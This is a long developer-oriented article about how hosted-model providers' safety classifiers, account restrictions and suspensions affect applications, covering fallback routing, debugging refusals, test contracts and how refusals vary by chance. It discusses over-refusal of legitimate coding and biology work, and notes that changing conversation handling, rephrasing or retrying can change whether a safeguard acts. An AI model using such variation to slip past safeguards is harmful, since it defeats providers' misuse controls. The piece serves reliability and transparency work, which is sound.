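### Why identical requests can get different results

If a provider takes patterns into account, it will sometimes treat identical requests differently on purpose. Suppose two companies send the patching agent's exact request to the same OpenAI model. The company whose data OpenAI doesn't retain may get a `cyber_policy` error, presumably because OpenAI can't review that company's past traffic and has to judge each request as it arrives. The other company gets its patch, though a suspicious request may count towards a later restriction on its account.

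Which safeguards apply also depends on the companies' histories, any approval for security work and, less obviously, how each program stores its conversations. OpenAI's monitoring for agents that misread their instructions can stop a conversation only if OpenAI can identify which requests belong to that conversation. OpenAI can do this in its Responses API when the developer uses certain features, such as one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Without those features, the monitoring can send an alert but can't stop the agent. A developer could therefore change which safeguards apply by rewriting how the program manages its conversations, without changing the prompt.

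From a provider's perspective, it is reasonable to treat customers differently, because the same request can mean different things coming from different people. But developers then can't rely on a test from one account to predict results on another.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The suspension of Fable 5 was an extreme case, because developers lost the whole model without warning. On June 12, three days after the launch, a US government export-control directive barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that was available to approved organisations. Anthropic said the directive contained no specific details of the security concern, but the company understood that it was about a reported bypass. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for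 everyone.

API developers could learn of the suspension from Anthropic's status page. The notice, preserved in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), went up about three and a half hours after the directive arrived and contained little more than its title and a link to Anthropic's statement. Amazon's cloud service posted its own notice about half an hour later, preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Amazon's notice was more useful to developers looking for a replacement because it confirmed that Opus 4.8 and all other models still worked. IsDown, which collects status notices from many companies, listed both incidents as "minor", so developers who watched only for major outages could have missed them.

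Programs that called either model got errors, and their developers had no time to migrate, according to *Claude Fable 5 went offline in 72 hours*, a post on the developer site dev.to. The patching agent would have failed that night unless its developer had already set up another model.

The government relaxed the restrictions in steps. On June 26, it approved the return of Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. The group consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day. Customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds waited longer.

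Fable 5 came back with a new safety classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic found that the classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On June 30, the company also warned that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks". It gave no figure for the increase and no examples of the tasks.

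Developers therefore had a day's notice but could not use it for testing, because the model was still offline. The patching agent's developer could have run a hundred advisories through Fable 5 on June 11 and found that every one worked. Those results would have been of little use by July 1, and the developer could have replaced them only by rerunning the tests on the live model.

Some users soon reported that the model restricted more coding tasks than before and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. The coding complaints match Anthropic's warning. The biology complaints are harder to explain, because Anthropic described the new classifier as a response to a cybersecurity report, and the original biology safeguards were already very broad. Without a record of what had changed, users couldn't tell a new restriction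 from an old one they hadn't noticed.

Whether the new classifier was justified depends on what the alternative was. Anthropic's own tests found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the software vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. On that evidence, the classifier inconvenienced ordinary programmers to block something that gave attackers little extra help. But *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the added safeguards as part of Anthropic's agreement with the government. If the choice was between a stricter Fable 5 and no Fable 5, most developers were better off with the stricter model, and Anthropic could offer it only because it was free to change its safeguards.

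### Fast changes and late notice

Urgency explains why Anthropic couldn't warn developers before the suspension, but not why the written record was incomplete afterwards. In mid-June, Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for the API listed a minor feature on Amazon's cloud on June 10 and the retirement of two older models on June 15, which Anthropic had announced two months earlier, but not the suspension. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for its Claude apps recorded both the suspension and the return, but didn't mention the new classifier. Anthropic could have written the missing entries in minutes without delaying anything.

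Developers can get even less information when a provider acts against a single account. In the OpenAI forum thread *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer described using the coding agent Codex to build a tool that exported customer records from the developer's own software. Codex wrote the code without objection. About a day later, OpenAI sent an automated warning for cyber abuse. The developer appealed, but the warning stood, and the reply didn't identify the prompt, the policy or anything to avoid in future. A later respondent in the thread promised to pass on the request for clearer information but gave no timeline.

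This is only the developer's account, and it may be incomplete. Still, a warning is supposed to give people a chance to change what they are doing, and this developer didn't know what to change. OpenAI could have named the relevant section of its usage policies without revealing how its detection works.

Providers can't always explain an intervention fully. For example, when OpenAI ends a conversation because an agent may have misread its instructions, it can't give a detailed explanation to customers whose data it doesn't retain. Those customers accepted less explanation in exchange for more privacy.

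Makers of ordinary software face a similar problem when they fix a security flaw, because a full description of the flaw would help attackers break into computers that don't have the fix yet. They usually release the patch first, with a short notice giving the affected versions and the flaw's severity, and publish the technical details later. Google, for example, often keeps the details of security bugs in its Chrome browser private until most users have installed the update. Customers don't need those details to know that something has changed and that they should check their systems.

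The comparison with software patches has limits. When a provider updates a classifier on its own servers, the change reaches every customer of that service at once. This leaves no unpatched copies for attackers to target, which removes one reason to delay publishing the details. But a good patch closes a flaw completely, while attackers can keep probing a classifier for gaps. An exact description of what the classifier blocks could help them for as long as it runs. Customers can often delay a software patch while they test it, but they can't delay a change to a classifier on someone else's server, so prompt notice matters more to them, even if it contains few details.

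Anthropic has shown it can document a security change quickly. On October 7, it restricted the tool its hosted agents use to open web pages. The tool now opens only addresses that have already appeared in certain parts of the session, such as a user's message or a search result. This makes it harder for an attacker to trick an agent into sending private data to a web address. Anthropic's release notes give the reason for the change, the error an agent receives and a way to allow a blocked address.

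This rule was easier to document than a classifier because it is simple and attackers gain little from knowing it. A notice for the new Fable 5 classifier would have to be vaguer, but it could still give the date, the model, the policy area and the kinds of legitimate work most likely to be adversely affected. Anthropic published most of this information on June 30, in the middle of a long announcement about export controls.

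## The case for building applications that tolerate interventions

Even with prompt, detailed notice, the patching agent's developer could have learned which advisories the new classifier would block only by running them. People who hold the third position conclude that developers should write code that can handle interventions, however open providers become. They treat a hosted model as a dependency, meaning outside software that an application needs to run, and assume it can change or decline a request at any time.

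Programmers usually keep using one version of a library until a newer one passes their tests. They can't do this for the classifiers, filters and servers around a hosted model, which can change by accident as well as on purpose. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025 although nothing in the API had changed, including routing errors that hit up to 16% of requests.

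### Contracts, tests and gates

Chishti and colleagues propose that developers write down what they need from a model and check for it themselves. Their framework starts with a production contract, which lists required behaviours and a measurable threshold for each. A test suite groups prompts by what would go wrong if the model failed, and scores each group separately. A compatibility gate compares the scores with the contract and blocks a model update until it passes or someone has reviewed the failure.

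One example is an assistant that writes code for backend systems. Its database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, including some mandatory ones. Its structured data must follow the required format every time, and its code must contain no security violations. Scoring these requirements separately matters because a new model could write better database code but worse structured data, raising the average score while breaking the application.

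A contract for the patching agent might look like this:

| Group | What the test checks | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | The patched library passes its existing tests | At least 95% |
| New tests | The test fails on the old code and passes on the new | At least 90% |
| Format | The program can parse the reply | 100% |
| Interventions | The requested model answers an ordinary advisory itself | At least 90% |

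Chishti and colleagues tried the approach on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts covering authentication, data validation and structured output, and ran each three to five times. Database and authentication code stayed consistent across models, while structured output varied more. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in extra metadata.

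One of their results looks like a safety intervention. Given a prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 generated the requested JSON, a common format for structured data, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON because of security concerns. An empty JSON object is still valid JSON and would pass a test that checked only the format, so a contract needs at least one test of the content for each test of the format.

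In another case, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's infrastructure had changed without notice. That is possible, but they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so a single failure is weak evidence of a change. Developers need more runs to detect a change when more of the variation is due to chance.

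The trial was small, and the researchers ran it by hand through Claude's web interface, which doesn't show exact model versions or let users fix the settings. An application that calls the API could behave differently. The researchers also set their thresholds by intuition and had no way to measure how much of a model's relevant behaviour the 25 prompts covered. Their results show that grouped tests can catch problems that an overall score hides, but not how often a gate would block a bad update or raise a false alarm.

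A gate also can't stop a provider from changing a classifier behind the model name already in the code, and a larger trial wouldn't remove this limit. It can stop a move to a new model because the developer chooses when to change the name. When the provider changes a classifier, the tests can only alert the developer, and only if the developer keeps running them when nothing seems to have changed.

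Claude Fable 5's return in July 2026 shows what such an alarm could catch. According to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, the model scored 54.8% on the company's software engineering benchmark, about 10 points less than in June. Its score on observability tasks, which involve diagnosing faults from the records that running software produces, fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Its integration score fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%, so a developer who tested only integration would have noticed almost no change. Mercor attributes the overall fall to the new classifier, which sent more blocked prompts to Claude Opus 4.8, but doesn't report how many tasks Opus answered.

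### Falling back to another model

When the patching agent's request fails, the agent can hold the advisory for an engineer, as in the earlier code, or try another model. If a developer adds a `fallbacks` setting to the request, Anthropic's API tries the other model itself before it replies.

The simplest value for this setting is `"default"`. With it, Anthropic picks the substitute model based on the category of the refusal, and can change its recommendations without developers changing their code. It doesn't publish the routing for each model. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 with default routing in September. Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, which produced about 4% of the output tokens (word fragments).

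A developer can instead name up to three models, which the API tries in order. Each must be a permitted substitute for the original model. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, the permitted substitutes for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Naming the models suits a developer with a production contract, because the developer can run the same tests on each substitute beforehand, whereas default routing could one day send a request to a model the developer has never tested.

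The third option is to retry from the developer's own program. Anthropic's programming library includes a component that detects refusals and resends the refused requests to a list of other models. Developers can also write this logic themselves, and sometimes have to. The server-side version doesn't work for batch jobs or for Claude Haiku 5.5, and it is available on fewer of the cloud platforms that sell Claude. It also can't send a request to another company's model.

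Only a classifier's refusal triggers the server-side version. If the model itself declines in prose, the API returns that text as a normal answer. If the requested model is overloaded or fails, the program gets the error. The setting would therefore probably not have helped on June 12, when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and calls to it returned errors, even though Opus 4.8 was still working. A developer who wants to handle outages as well as refusals needs separate code for outages.

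When Fable 5 declines tonight's advisory before writing anything and Opus 4.8 writes the patch, these are the important parts of the response:

| Part of the response | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `model` | Opus 4.8, although the agent asked for Fable 5 |
| `stop_reason` | `end_turn` |
| `content`, first item | A `fallback` marker with both models' names and the refusal's category, `cyber` |
| `content`, second item | The patch, as ordinary text |
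| `usage.iterations` | A `message` entry for Fable 5's attempt, then a `fallback_message` entry for Opus 4.8's |

Because the stop reason is the normal one, the branch that the agent uses for refusals never runs. The evidence of the intervention is elsewhere. A marker of type `fallback` shows where one model gave way to the other and why, and `usage.iterations` lists every attempt. The agent could use that list to label the patch:

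```python
attempts = reply.usage.iterations or []
substitute = any(a.type == "fallback_message" for a in attempts)

if reply.stop_reason == "end_turn":
    save_and_test(reply, extra_review=substitute)
```

The list is more reliable than the marker because of sticky routing. Once a conversation has fallen back, the API records which model answered and, for about an hour, sends later requests in that conversation straight to it. This avoids a refusal on every turn, but because no model declines those later requests, their responses contain no marker. If the patching agent requests a patch and then, in the same conversation, a one-line summary of it, Opus may write the summary too, even if that request is harmless. The agent can't rely on this routing, because Anthropic describes it as best-effort and warns that the API may try the original model again at any time.

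When a classifier intervenes partway through an answer, what happens next depends on whether the response is streamed. In a streamed response, the text already sent remains, the marker follows it, and the substitute model continues from that point, so two models write the answer. In a non-streamed response, the API drops the unfinished text, though the developer still pays for it, and the substitute starts again without receiving it. The non-streamed version is probably safer for a patch, because one model writes all of it.

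If the conversation continues after such a switch, the program should send the marker back in its original position and leave out any tool call that the first model began before the switch, because the call may be incomplete.

The fallback that applications depend on also changes. At Fable 5's launch, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explained that a stream contained no marker if a classifier blocked the request before any output. By November, such a stream began with the marker. Billing changed too. In June, Anthropic didn't charge for input when a classifier refused a request before any output. It now charges for these refusals in three categories, including `bio`, where it measures few false positives, but still not in `cyber`.

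### Why repeating the request rarely works

A program normally handles a dropped connection by waiting a moment and sending the same request again. Doing this after a refusal usually produces another refusal, because the content that triggered the classifier is still in the request. In a long conversation, that content may be many turns back. Anthropic advises developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or to clear the history, before they continue with the same model.

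Some refusals disappear on a second attempt because classifiers and models can give different results from run to run. But a program that relies on retries will send many flagged requests, and a provider that looks for patterns may count them against the account. The agent should therefore limit retries. Anthropic recommends a separate limit for each request, because a single turn can produce several refusals when an agent delegates work to subagents. Each subagent also needs its own fallback setting.

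Retry code can also bypass the fallback. Bricken and colleagues point out that features such as a "regenerate" button often build their own requests and omit the fallback setting. The same could happen in the patching agent if its developer set up fallback for the main request but forgot the function that requests a second patch after the first fails.

### Finding which layer acted

A developer who wants to fix a refusal first has to find out what caused it. The following procedure combines advice from providers with ordinary debugging practice:

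1. Read the raw response, including the status code, error code, stop reason and model name. From Anthropic, a stop reason of `refusal` points to a classifier, a 400 error to input validation, and an apology in ordinary text to the model. An empty answer with a normal stop reason is usually no refusal at all. Anthropic explains that it typically means the model considered its turn complete, often after a tool result.
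2. Save the request ID and the time. The provider's staff can use the ID to look up the request. Programming libraries often hide it, so the developer may need to ask for the response headers.
3. Send a minimal call, such as "Hello", from the same account to the same model, without a system prompt, tools, documents or history.
4. If the minimal call works, start from the full request and remove one piece at a time until the refusal stops.
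5. If the minimal call fails, send it to another model, and then from another project or account.

The results narrow down the cause:

| Result | Where to look |
|---|---|
| "Hello" works, the full request fails | System prompt, tools, documents or history |
| "Hello" fails on one model only | A check specific to that model, or a restriction on the account's use of it |
| "Hello" fails on every model | Account, project or deployment settings |

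For an agent, step 4 has to include what the tools returned. The company LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 on biology tasks and reported in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* that, on most of its benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In the median case, the model had already run four commands. In 40% of these cases, it had opened a particular type of data file. A developer who studied only the opening prompt could have missed the cause.

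In August 2025, a developer followed most of these steps but still didn't learn why GPT-5 was rejecting ordinary prompts that worked on GPT-4 and other models (OpenAI forum thread, *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy*). A new project and a new API key made no difference. OpenAI's support staff then suggested an API call containing only the word "Hello". If that worked, they said, the cause was probably hidden text in the tool the developer had used to write prompts.

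The request failed with a 400 error, the code `invalid_prompt`, and a message that the prompt might violate OpenAI's usage policy. There was no context to remove, so the procedure had ruled out everything the developer controlled. That left some combination of the account and the model as the remaining explanation. Another user in the thread posted the same error from a different organisation.

OpenAI's support staff then acknowledged that the same message covered three different mechanisms: content rules, classifiers for things such as jailbreaks, and account restrictions. Only OpenAI could tell which had acted. The developer had supplied a request ID, but six days after the first test "Hello" still failed, and support had no timeline for a fix. The thread doesn't show the cause. If each mechanism had returned its own code, the developer would have known on the first day which one had acted.

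A similar case on Azure in April 2026 ended better but is no easier to explain. *GPT 5.4 in the deployment always responded* (He, 2026) describes a previously working deployment that one day began answering even "hi" with an apology, though neither the code nor the system prompt had changed. Turning off the model's web search tool eased the problem, which is the kind of clue that step 4 can produce.

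A Microsoft moderator wrote that the issue "seems" to come from the system that manages content filters, where the severity threshold for GPT-5 models was set to high. This doesn't explain why the search tool mattered. It also fits poorly with Microsoft's documentation, in which a filtered prompt produces an error rather than a polite sentence. The tool may have added text that the model or a filter reacted to, but the thread contains no raw response that could show whether it did. The user got a working deployment, but the cause remained unclear, so he might have to start again if the problem returned.

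In June 2026, a greeting also led to a model switch in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to *It blocked us at 'hello'*, Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that nearly every session switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 on the first turn. The software company Hyrax (2026) reports that this happened with a bare "hello" in six sessions in a row. Famulare concluded that the classifier was reacting to the fixed text that Claude Code sends before the user's message, such as its system prompt and tool descriptions.

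That would explain the otherwise absurd result, because a coding agent sends even a one-word message as part of a long request. But much of the text Claude Code adds is presumably the same for every user, and Famulare described the problem as affecting his own account, so something else in his setup may have contributed. Sending "hello" directly through the API, without the added text, would have been a useful next test.

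### Counting what error rates miss

The developer also has to notice that something is wrong. An alarm on the error rate won't detect refusals from Anthropic's classifiers, because those refusals arrive as successful responses.

Anthropic recommends recording one event for each refusal and another for each answer from a fallback model, and setting an alert on the gap between the two counts. If the patching agent records six refusals and six fallback answers in a night, every advisory got an answer. If it records six refusals and only two fallback answers, four advisories got none. Part of the program may lack the fallback setting, or the fallback model may have been overloaded.

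Sticky routing complicates this count. If one refusal is followed by five requests that go straight to Opus, the developer will count one refusal and six fallback answers, and the five extra answers could hide five refusals elsewhere that got no answer. The developer can avoid this by separately counting sticky answers, which can be identified because their list of attempts contains a fallback entry but no entry for the requested model.

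There can also be a serious problem when the gap is zero. If Fable 5 declined every advisory and Opus 4.8 answered every one, no answers would be missing, but the company would have replaced its chosen model without deciding to. The company therefore needs a separate alarm for the share of answers that come from a substitute.

Test suites also need to distinguish refusals from failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains Inspect, a tool for evaluating models. By default, a task that ends in a refusal typically scores zero, which UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes as "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". A developer who saw the patching agent's score drop from 95% to 80% wouldn't know whether the model had become worse at patching or was refusing more often. Inspect can mark a refused task as an error instead, and it counts the fallbacks in each task.

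UK AISI writes in Inspect's documentation that the API doesn't report the category of the original refusal when a fallback succeeds, but Anthropic's current documentation includes the category in the marker. A developer should check a real response before building an alarm on that field.

None of these counts includes refusals in prose or weakened answers, because no field marks them. The production contract has to catch those by checking the work itself. The patching agent can do this by running each patch and test. A program that writes summaries has no such check, so its developer would have to review samples.

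The code that handles refusals needs testing too, and waiting for a real refusal is slow. In 2025, a page published by Anthropic included a string that developers could send to trigger a refusal, but the current version of the page no longer includes it. A developer can instead save the response from a real refusal and feed it to the program, which costs nothing and works with any provider. Both methods can show whether the program handles a refusal correctly, but not which advisories will cause one.

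### What tolerance costs

Fallback keeps an application running, but the answers may be worse, depending on how well the substitute model handles the task. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, reports Vals AI's tests of Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure and 93.18% when Opus 4.8's answers to the refused questions counted. The score with fallback was still the second best of any model.

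Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a different result on harder work. It tested the model on SRE Bench, named for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. A fallback model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% with those tasks included and 10.69% when they counted as failures. That works out to a success rate of about 42% on tasks that Fable 5.1 handled alone and 16% on tasks where a substitute stepped in. The tasks that trigger classifiers may be harder, so the substitute may not account for the whole difference. Still, a developer who had chosen Fable 5.1 for this work would have had a substitute step in on about three-quarters of the tasks.

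Testing costs money as well. One full run of Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert questions, cost about $2,174 with Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. A company's own test suite can be far smaller. If the patching agent's developer tests 40 old advisories five times each, using 30,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens per test, the suite costs about $110 at Fable 5.1's list prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Running it nightly would cost about $3,300 a month.

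That is a small expense for a bank but a large one for a two-person company. A cheaper plan is to run a few advisories every night and the full suite only when those fail or the provider announces a change. The nightly run could miss a small shift, but it would catch a classifier that had started blocking most of the agent's work. The full suite is also worth running after a provider loosens a safeguard, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier in August. Otherwise a company may keep sending work to a weaker model for months after it has stopped being necessary.

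A harder problem is that a production contract binds only the developer who wrote it. The provider usually doesn't know it exists. If the gate fails after the provider makes an unannounced change, the developer can rewrite the prompt, switch models or complain. A large customer may be able to speak to an engineer. The developer who couldn't say "Hello" to GPT-5 got an apology and a promise to pass the problem on.

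Thousands of companies also waste effort when they run similar tests to discover a change that the provider could have announced once. In practice, tolerating interventions depends on providers reporting them. Anthropic's fallback works because a classifier's refusal has a type that software can recognise, and it doesn't start when a refusal arrives as prose.

### Running the model in-house

A developer who wants no surprises from a provider can run an open-weight model instead. Companies that release these models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Nobody else can then add a classifier in front of the model, redirect its requests or suspend the developer's account. The weights change only when the developer replaces them, so a compatibility gate can block any change.

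This no longer requires using a poor model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis' index in July 2026. But running a model of that class takes expensive hardware and people to maintain it, so many of the small developers who have the least influence over providers can't do it. Relying on such a model can also carry political risk. A White House adviser accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 from Fable 5's outputs, and the US Treasury secretary threatened sanctions. Some experts doubted the accusation because Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks.

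An open-weight model can still refuse requests, and it writes its refusals as prose. But its refusal behavior doesn't change over time, so the patching agent's developer could find most refusals by running a few hundred old advisories once. The developer would also have to take over the provider's job of preventing misuse. That may be manageable for an agent that only reads advisories and writes patches. A public chatbot would need its own filters, and its developer would have to decide how many legitimate requests to block.

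Most companies can use both a hosted model and an open-weight one. The patching agent could use a hosted model by default and a smaller open-weight model for the advisories that the hosted one declines. The developer would have to write the code to switch between them, since Anthropic's fallback works only with Claude models, and test the smaller model's patches against the same contract.

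## How much of the variation between runs is chance

The patching agent's contract requires the hosted model to answer at least 90% of ordinary advisories itself. Suppose the agent sends an advisory on Monday and gets a patch, then sends exactly the same text on Tuesday and gets a refusal. If the provider tightened a classifier overnight, the developer could have learned of the change from a changelog and fixed the problem once. But perhaps the model has always refused this advisory one time in twenty, in which case nothing has changed and the developer has to plan for a possible refusal every night.

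An identical request can get different results for three broad reasons:

- Sampling: the model picks its words partly at random.
- Server arithmetic: rounding errors depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same moment.
- A real change: the provider has adjusted a safeguard, restricted the account or sent the request to another model.

Timing helps tell a real change from chance. If the developer sends ten copies of the advisory within a minute and gets seven patches and three refusals, chance is the most likely explanation, because accounts and classifiers rarely switch back and forth that fast. A provider testing a new classifier on part of its traffic could also produce mixed results. If every copy worked until noon on Tuesday and none has worked since, something has changed.

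### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. Raising a setting called temperature makes the probabilities more even. If token *i* has the score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, the token's probability is proportional to exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*).

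Suppose that at temperature 1 the model has a 90% chance of starting its reply to the advisory with "Here" and a 10% chance of starting with "Sorry". Halving the temperature squares the ratio of these probabilities, from 9:1 to 81:1, which lowers the chance of "Sorry" to about 1.2%. At temperature 0 the software always picks the more likely token, "Here". A reply that starts with "Sorry" usually continues as a refusal, so the random choice of one token can determine the whole reply.

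Because the model's output varies randomly between runs, a safety classifier that reads it can block some runs and not others, even if it always applies the same rule. For example, if a classifier blocks any test that opens a network connection, and the model writes such a test in 3 runs out of 100, the developer sees a 3% refusal rate.

On a first request, a classifier that reads only the input gets the same text in every run, so the main model's sampling can't affect its decision. But in an agent, the second request includes the model's first answer, so sampling can change what the classifier reads. This is probably common, since on most of LatchBio's benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had started work.

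Developers can't reduce this variation by lowering the temperature on Anthropic's recent models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to omit the setting, and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any value other than the default, according to Anthropic's release notes. The default is 1.0, the top of the allowed range, according to *Method*, a reference page for one of Anthropic's programming libraries. *Method* also warns that results are not fully deterministic even at 0.0.

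### Why temperature zero still varies

The best-known explanation of that warning is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. The company's researchers asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

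The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup>, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away. If it instead subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> from 10<sup>20</sup> and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

The same advisory can get slightly different scores at 2 a.m. and at noon because a busy server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and its graphics processor (GPU) code splits up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. That size depends on how many other people are using the server, which no single customer can see or control. People often blame the GPU's many cores, which may finish their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab shows that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models. A server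 that receives exactly the same set of requests twice will normally return exactly the same answers.

These tiny differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. They caused a harmless change of wording in the answer about Feynman's birthplace. If "Here" and "Sorry" were almost equally likely, the model would write a patch on some nights and refuse on others.

Newer models may be more exposed to chance variation between runs. Many are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few specialised parts of the network. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the other requests in a batch can influence which parts a token uses. Reasoning models also write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives small differences more time to grow. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that rounding differences in early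 tokens can cascade into different chains of thought and change a model's accuracy. Anthropic says developers can't turn reasoning off in Fable 5.2, although the model determines when and how much it reasons.

### What software and providers offer

Thinking Machines Lab also removed the effect by rewriting the GPU code so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. With this code, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

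Developers who run their own models can now use the same method. *Batch Invariance* describes a beta mode in vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models. Developers turn it on with one setting. It also works above temperature 0 if they fix the seed, the number that starts the random draws. The model then still samples, but it makes the same draws every time. *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode in SGLang, a competing program.

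Deterministic code is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard code and 42 to 55 seconds with the batch-invariant versions, which the company had not tried hard to optimise. Providers mix many customers' requests in one batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) points out that if one customer needs a deterministic answer, the whole batch has to run through the slower code. In one test, this cut the server's output by 56%. Newer systems such as *CoRun* (2026) are designed to recover the speed by scheduling requests more carefully. *Vosti* (2026) argues that the scheduler and the cache have to be deterministic as well as the GPU code, because they determine what the GPU code receives.

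Hosted providers promise much less. In 2023, OpenAI let developers send a seed and returned a "system fingerprint", a code that identified the configuration of its servers. It said outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, settings and fingerprint matched. Microsoft, which offered the same feature on Azure, warned that some variation was "not uncommon" even when all three matched. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes its seed as a best effort. Cohere, a smaller provider, says a fixed seed will give the same tokens, but that model updates may invalidate it.

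Developers could use OpenAI's fingerprint to tell some real changes from chance. If the patching agent's refusals began on the day the fingerprint changed, the developer could suspect a change on OpenAI's side. But users in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* say that OpenAI has since deprecated the seed in one of its APIs and left it out of the newer one.

### Larsen's measurements

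In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often chance changes a refusal into an answer. Larsen tested four open-weight models on 876 harmful prompts from two standard test sets. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial APIs. Each model responded to each prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

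The flip rate is the share of prompts that received more than one label. Across all 20 runs it ranged from 18.4% to 27.7%.

| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
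| Average | 7.8% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 19.4% | 24.9% |

A flip rate of 25% means that a quarter of prompts got at least one response with an unusual label in 20 runs, not that the next response has a one-in-four chance of being different. Because one such response is enough for a prompt to count as flipped, the rate rises with the number of runs. A prompt with a 1% chance of an unusual label on each run has about a 5% chance of flipping in 5 runs and an 18% chance in 20. The single-temperature columns cover five runs each, so they aren't directly comparable with the last column.

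Larsen's stability index gives a better idea of the size of the effect. It is the share of a prompt's responses that have the most common label. One request for copyrighted content produced 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. A prompt that gets the same label every time scores 1. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8. Depending on the model, between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts were unstable.

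The average index was 0.946, so about 5% of responses differed from the usual label for their prompt. Chance had little effect on most prompts and a large effect on a few.

Many of the few unstable prompts concerned copyright. Of the 112 copyright prompts, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Larsen sorted the prompts into topics by keyword, so the categories are rough, but the pattern makes sense. These models have probably learned a clear rule about self-harm, whereas it is debatable whether reciting a song's lyrics is harmful at all.

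### How far the results carry over

Some of the variation comes from the judge. Larsen checked prompts for which a model had given five byte-for-byte identical responses at temperature 0. The judge still gave mixed labels on 9 of 154 such prompts for Qwen 2.5, but on only 1 of 643 for Llama. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge. When Llama 3.1 70B was the judge instead, Llama 3.1 8B's overall flip rate was 32% rather than 27.3%.

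A change from a refusal to a partial answer is less serious than a change from a refusal to full compliance, but both count equally as flips. If partial answers are counted as refusals, which makes sense for a program that needs a complete patch, the average flip rate falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. If they are counted as compliance, it falls to 17.8%.

The same data suggest that rounding usually changes the wording of an answer but not the decision. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to only 17.6% of prompts, but its labels flipped on just 9.2%. Most of Llama's instability came from sampling, since its flip rate rose from 5.1% to 23.6% as the temperature increased. Qwen 3's rate rose much less, from 12.0% to 18.4%.

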